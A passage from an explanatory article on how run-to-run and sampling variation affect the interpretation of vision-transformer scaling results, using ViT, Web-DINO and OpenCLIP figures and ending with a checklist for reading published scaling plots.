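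ViT-e and ViT-22B probably share well over 64% of their errors, since many of the remaining errors are on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs that every model gets wrong. The gap between them is therefore likely to be real for these two sets of weights. The individual gains from the last two Web-DINO steps are doubtful, because two separately trained models may well differ on more than 2,000 images. The combined gain of 0.34 points is much more likely to be real.

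### Variation between training runs

Sampling error covers only the choice of test images. The score also varies between pretraining runs of the same recipe, because each run starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order. To measure this variation, researchers would have to pretrain the same model several times, which almost nobody does at billions of parameters because each run is so expensive.

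Some published error ranges leave out the variation between pretraining runs, though they may appear to include it. Djolonga and colleagues mention that repeats gave almost identical results, but they repeated the probe, not the pretraining. Zhai and colleagues give ViT-G's fine-tuned accuracy as 90.45 ± 0.03, a range that presumably comes from fine-tuning one pretrained backbone several times. For ObjectNet they give 70.53 ± 0.52, so the same procedure can be far noisier on a harder test.

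The 2021 study contains something close to repeated pretraining. Its models trained on 1 billion and on 3 billion images had each processed about 490 million after 120,000 steps, so no image had been repeated in either run. If the smaller dataset is a random sample of the larger one, the two runs are nearly the same experiment up to that point. The ten-shot scores were then 65.9% and 66.0% for B/16, and 71.3% and 71.5% for L/16. Earlier in training, the paired scores had differed by up to 0.9 points.

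The results for Ti/16, which has only 5.5 million parameters, are less reassuring. Zhai and colleagues trained it on four datasets, and because it gains almost nothing from extra images, those runs can serve as rough repeats. Their ten-shot scores ranged from 50.5% to 51.8% after 2 million steps and from 51.6% to 52.2% after 4 million.

The two OpenCLIP runs with identical settings differed by 0.4 points in zero-shot accuracy, which is consistent with the variation of a few tenths of a point that seems normal for small models on noisy tests. Large models with a full linear probe probably vary less, and 0.1 points is a reasonable guess at the typical variation of one score. The difference between two runs would then typically be 0.14 points.

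If that guess is right, the 0.47-point gain from ViT-g to ViT-G is more than three times the typical difference between two runs of the same model and is very unlikely to be luck. The 0.28-point gain from ViT-G to ViT-e is twice the typical difference and the 0.25-point gain from ViT-e to ViT-22B slightly less than twice, so both are probably real but not certain. The last two Web-DINO steps are hardly larger than the typical difference, but the full Web-DINO gain from 1 to 7 billion parameters, 1.3 points, is about nine times that difference.

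Caballero and colleagues found that, for every type of data they studied, run-to-run variation matters more when performance is plotted against model size than against the amount of data. On some language tasks, seven model sizes were enough to predict the score of an eighth that was more than ten times larger. Scores on many other tasks varied so much between runs that predicting them would have required considerably more than seven sizes. Web-DINO has five sizes, and AIMv2 has four.

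With roughly the compute needed to train one 10-billion-parameter model, a developer could train three models at each of three sizes up to 2 billion parameters on the same number of images. These runs would provide less evidence about very large models, but they would show how much of the bend in the present curves is real rather than variation between training runs.

### Reading a published scaling plot

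Most of the mistakes that these examples invite can be caught by checking a few details of the plot and its caption.

- Find out what the horizontal axis measures. A curve against compute usually mixes model size with training length, so its slope isn't the return to parameters.
- Compare the recipes behind the points. Look for changes in training images, patch width, image size or probe, and for small models distilled from the largest one.
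- Read the numbers on the vertical axis. A plot that runs from 88% to 90% makes a quarter of a point look large, and a plot of accuracy hides how many of the remaining errors a step removes.
- Count the points and the constants in the curve. A curve with three constants through three points hasn't been tested.
- Look for a model that the researchers left out of the fit, and check how much larger it is than the largest model they used. Success at twice the size says little about ten times the size.
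- Ask how they chose the floor. If they left it out, the forecast for a very large model is probably too high. If they fitted it, look for the range of floors that fit almost as well.
- Check whether every run appears. A plot of only the best result at each level of compute favours lucky runs, and the levels with more runs have more chances to be lucky.
- Read what the error bars cover. Bars based on the test images or on repeated probes leave out the variation between pretraining runs.
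- Compare the last step with the same step on a second test set. ViT-22B's lead over ViT-e is 0.25 points on ImageNet and 2.8 on ObjectNet, so a curve fitted to one would badly mispredict the other.
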